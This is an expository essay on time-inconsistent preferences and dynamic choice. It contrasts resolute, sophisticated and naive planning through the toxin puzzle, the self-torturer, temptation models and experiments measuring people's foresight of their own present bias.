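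According to Verbeek, McClennen claims this advantage only when the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. That seems to cover replacing 6, 4, 2 with 5, 4, 3, but not with 6, 3, 3, which would make the second self worse off. Even within this limit, the selves can disagree about which plan is best. The first self prefers 5.5, 3.75, 2.75 and the second prefers 5, 4, 3, though every self prefers either plan to the equilibrium.

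In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Gold (2013) applies another cooperative idea, team reasoning, to the problem. Each member of a group asks what the group should do and then does her part, instead of asking what she should do given everyone else's behavior. A team of selves that reasoned this way could choose 5, 4, 3.

### The case for looking only forward

On the opposing view, only a person's present preferences and the consequences still open to her should count. Peter Hammond built a set of axioms around this principle in the 1980s. As Verbeek explains, Wlodek Rabinowicz similarly calls a plan performable only if the person will have no reason to abandon it after she starts. The plan 5, 4, 3 fails this test. By the time the second self chooses, the 7 units are already in the store, and nothing it does can make the first self take one back. The second self benefited because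 the first self expected it to show restraint, but doing so now lowers its utility by 0.03 units.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this difference. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would be paid in the morning, so by the afternoon drinking the toxin could only make you ill. If you foresee that you won't drink it, you apparently can't form the intention and can't win the money.

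Gauthier and McClennen hold that a person who rightly adopted the plan should drink the toxin. Many philosophers find this absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports much wider agreement about Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,001 settings and receives $10,000 each time he permanently moves up one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agonising. Nearly everyone thinks that he should stop somewhere, even though at each setting he would prefer to move up one more.

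Michael Bratman's theory of planning can separate the two cases. On this theory, a person has some reason to keep a plan while nothing is wrong with it, and she should generally avoid changes she will later regret. The self-torturer would regret taking one step too many, but someone who had the million dollars and poured the toxin away would presumably regret nothing. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, applies the theory to someone who values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards, and asks how following a rule she made in advance can be rational at the moment of temptation. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that she may be under rational pressure to change her present preference, in which case she need not act against it.

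Regret is a useful guide when a person's later view considers her whole life. It is less useful in the food example, where the last self cares only about the last meal and would regret every unit eaten before it. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, but then we need another way to decide which regrets should count.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are essential in cases like the self-torturer's. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web has to stop in time to finish the memo, but she doesn't have to stop at a moment she chose in advance. She only has to pass up what would be best at that moment some of the time, for the sake of the memo. This approach suits tasks made up of many small steps, but it doesn't help the second self, which has only one decision to make.

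### When an earlier plan deserves authority

The main argument for being resolute is that resolute people do better. David Velleman objects that this is circular, because choosing a method of choice by its success already assumes a standard for rational choice. Verbeek points out that this objection won't persuade someone who thinks success is the right standard for accepting a method. But he also doubts the argument, because if a person's ranking changes as her options shrink, it may be unclear which outcome counts as best, and so who has done better. He concludes that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be rational, depending on the circumstances.

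Why the preferences changed also seems to matter. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, mention someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to be a tax accountant. Hardly anyone would tell this person to be resolute about the earlier plan. The case for resolution seems strongest when the new preference will soon pass, the person has learned nothing new, and keeping the plan makes every self better off. Koboldt (1996), in *Consistent planning, backwards induction, and rule-governed behavior*, goes further, arguing that people may reasonably be unwilling to plan consistently in the usual sense and suggesting that committing oneself to rules may be a more natural solution.

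The forward-looking view is strongest as a way to predict what later selves will do. Even if the second self ought to eat only 4 units, the first self still needs to know whether it will. A person who reliably keeps her resolutions can leave 7 units, and 5, 4, 3 is then among the plans that she will follow, as Strotz required. The game between selves can still describe her if we include a penalty for breaking a resolution. If the penalty is more than 0.03 units of utility, the second self prefers to keep the plan. A defender of resolute choice would object that this turns a reason for acting into one more preference, but the first self can leave the same amount under either description.

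### Temptation without rival selves

Gul and Pesendorfer show that people's willingness to pay for commitment need not be evidence of a conflict between selves. They consider a person who can hold either a liquid asset, which she could spend early, or an illiquid one, which forces her to wait. She chooses the illiquid asset, although she would have spent the liquid one early.

If she has several selves, the illiquid asset helps the self that buys it and hurts the one that would have spent the money. On the temptation reading, her ranking stays the same in every period.

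1. She likes the illiquid asset best.
2. Next comes holding the liquid asset and spending it early.
3. She likes holding the liquid asset and resisting the temptation least, because resisting is so unpleasant.

Both readings predict the same choices. But on the temptation reading, the illiquid asset makes her better off in every period, so a policy is easier to judge. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest asking whether she would vote for the policy when the government introduces it.

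This seems to answer Strotz's question about welfare, but the answer depends on a ranking that her choices don't fully reveal. Once she holds the liquid asset, she can no longer choose the illiquid one. Her early spending shows that she prefers spending to resisting, but not that she wishes she had bought the illiquid asset.

A version of the theory in which people sometimes resist temptation does make different predictions. Suppose the second self has 6 units and can divide them only as 3 and 3 or as 4 and 2. As before, the first self prefers the equal division by 0.06, while the second prefers 4 and 2 by 0.085. If the second self's preferences measure temptation, resisting lowers the person's utility by α times 0.085. If α is 2, the loss is 0.17, which exceeds the 0.06 gain from dividing equally, so she gives in. If α is ½, the loss is only 0.04, so she resists and eats 3. She would still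 pay for a box to spare herself the effort of resisting, whereas a sophisticated agent of Strotz's kind never pays to remove an option that she wouldn't have taken.

### How well people foresee their own choices

All the equilibria between selves assume that each self correctly predicts the later ones. Gul and Pesendorfer propose testing this with choices alone. If a person has correct foresight and Strotz's kind of preferences, removing an option she never ends up taking should leave her valuing the remaining options as much as the full set. A naive first self in the two-division example expects the second to divide the food equally. Removing the equal division makes her value her prospects less, although she was never going to carry it out. A person who resists temptation also fails this test, but in the opposite direction, since removing the temptation makes her better off.

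In the beta-delta model, we can measure a person's foresight by β̂, the present bias she expects her later selves to have. It equals β if she is sophisticated, 1 if she is naive, and a value in between if she is partially naive.

With logarithmic utility, β̂ does not change how much the first self eats, but it does change how much she would give up for commitment. In the 12-unit example, a sophisticated first self would give up about a third of a unit for the locked box. A first self with β = ½ and β̂ = ¾ expects the second self to eat 3.43 units instead of 4, so she would give up only 0.06 units. Low demand for commitment devices is therefore weak evidence against present bias.

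Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin estimated β and β̂ in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Over several sessions, participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either that day or on a later date. They also predicted what they would choose when a later date arrived, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. At the same wage, they chose about a tenth fewer tasks for the same day than for later dates, which implies a β of about 0.83. Their predictions gave an estimated β̂ close to 1, so the participants, who were new to the task, were nearly naive about this tendency.

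People seem to predict their own choices better when they have made them many times. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman asked customers of a large payday lender to predict whether they would borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chances, but the other three-quarters were right on average. Borrowers were also willing to pay extra for a reward they would receive only if they stayed out of debt, which implies that they expected to be tempted. Correct foresight therefore looks like a better assumption for a habitual borrower than for someone facing a choice for the first time. However, individual borrowers could still be wrong even if the group was right on average, and the game between selves requires each person to predict her own behavior correctly.
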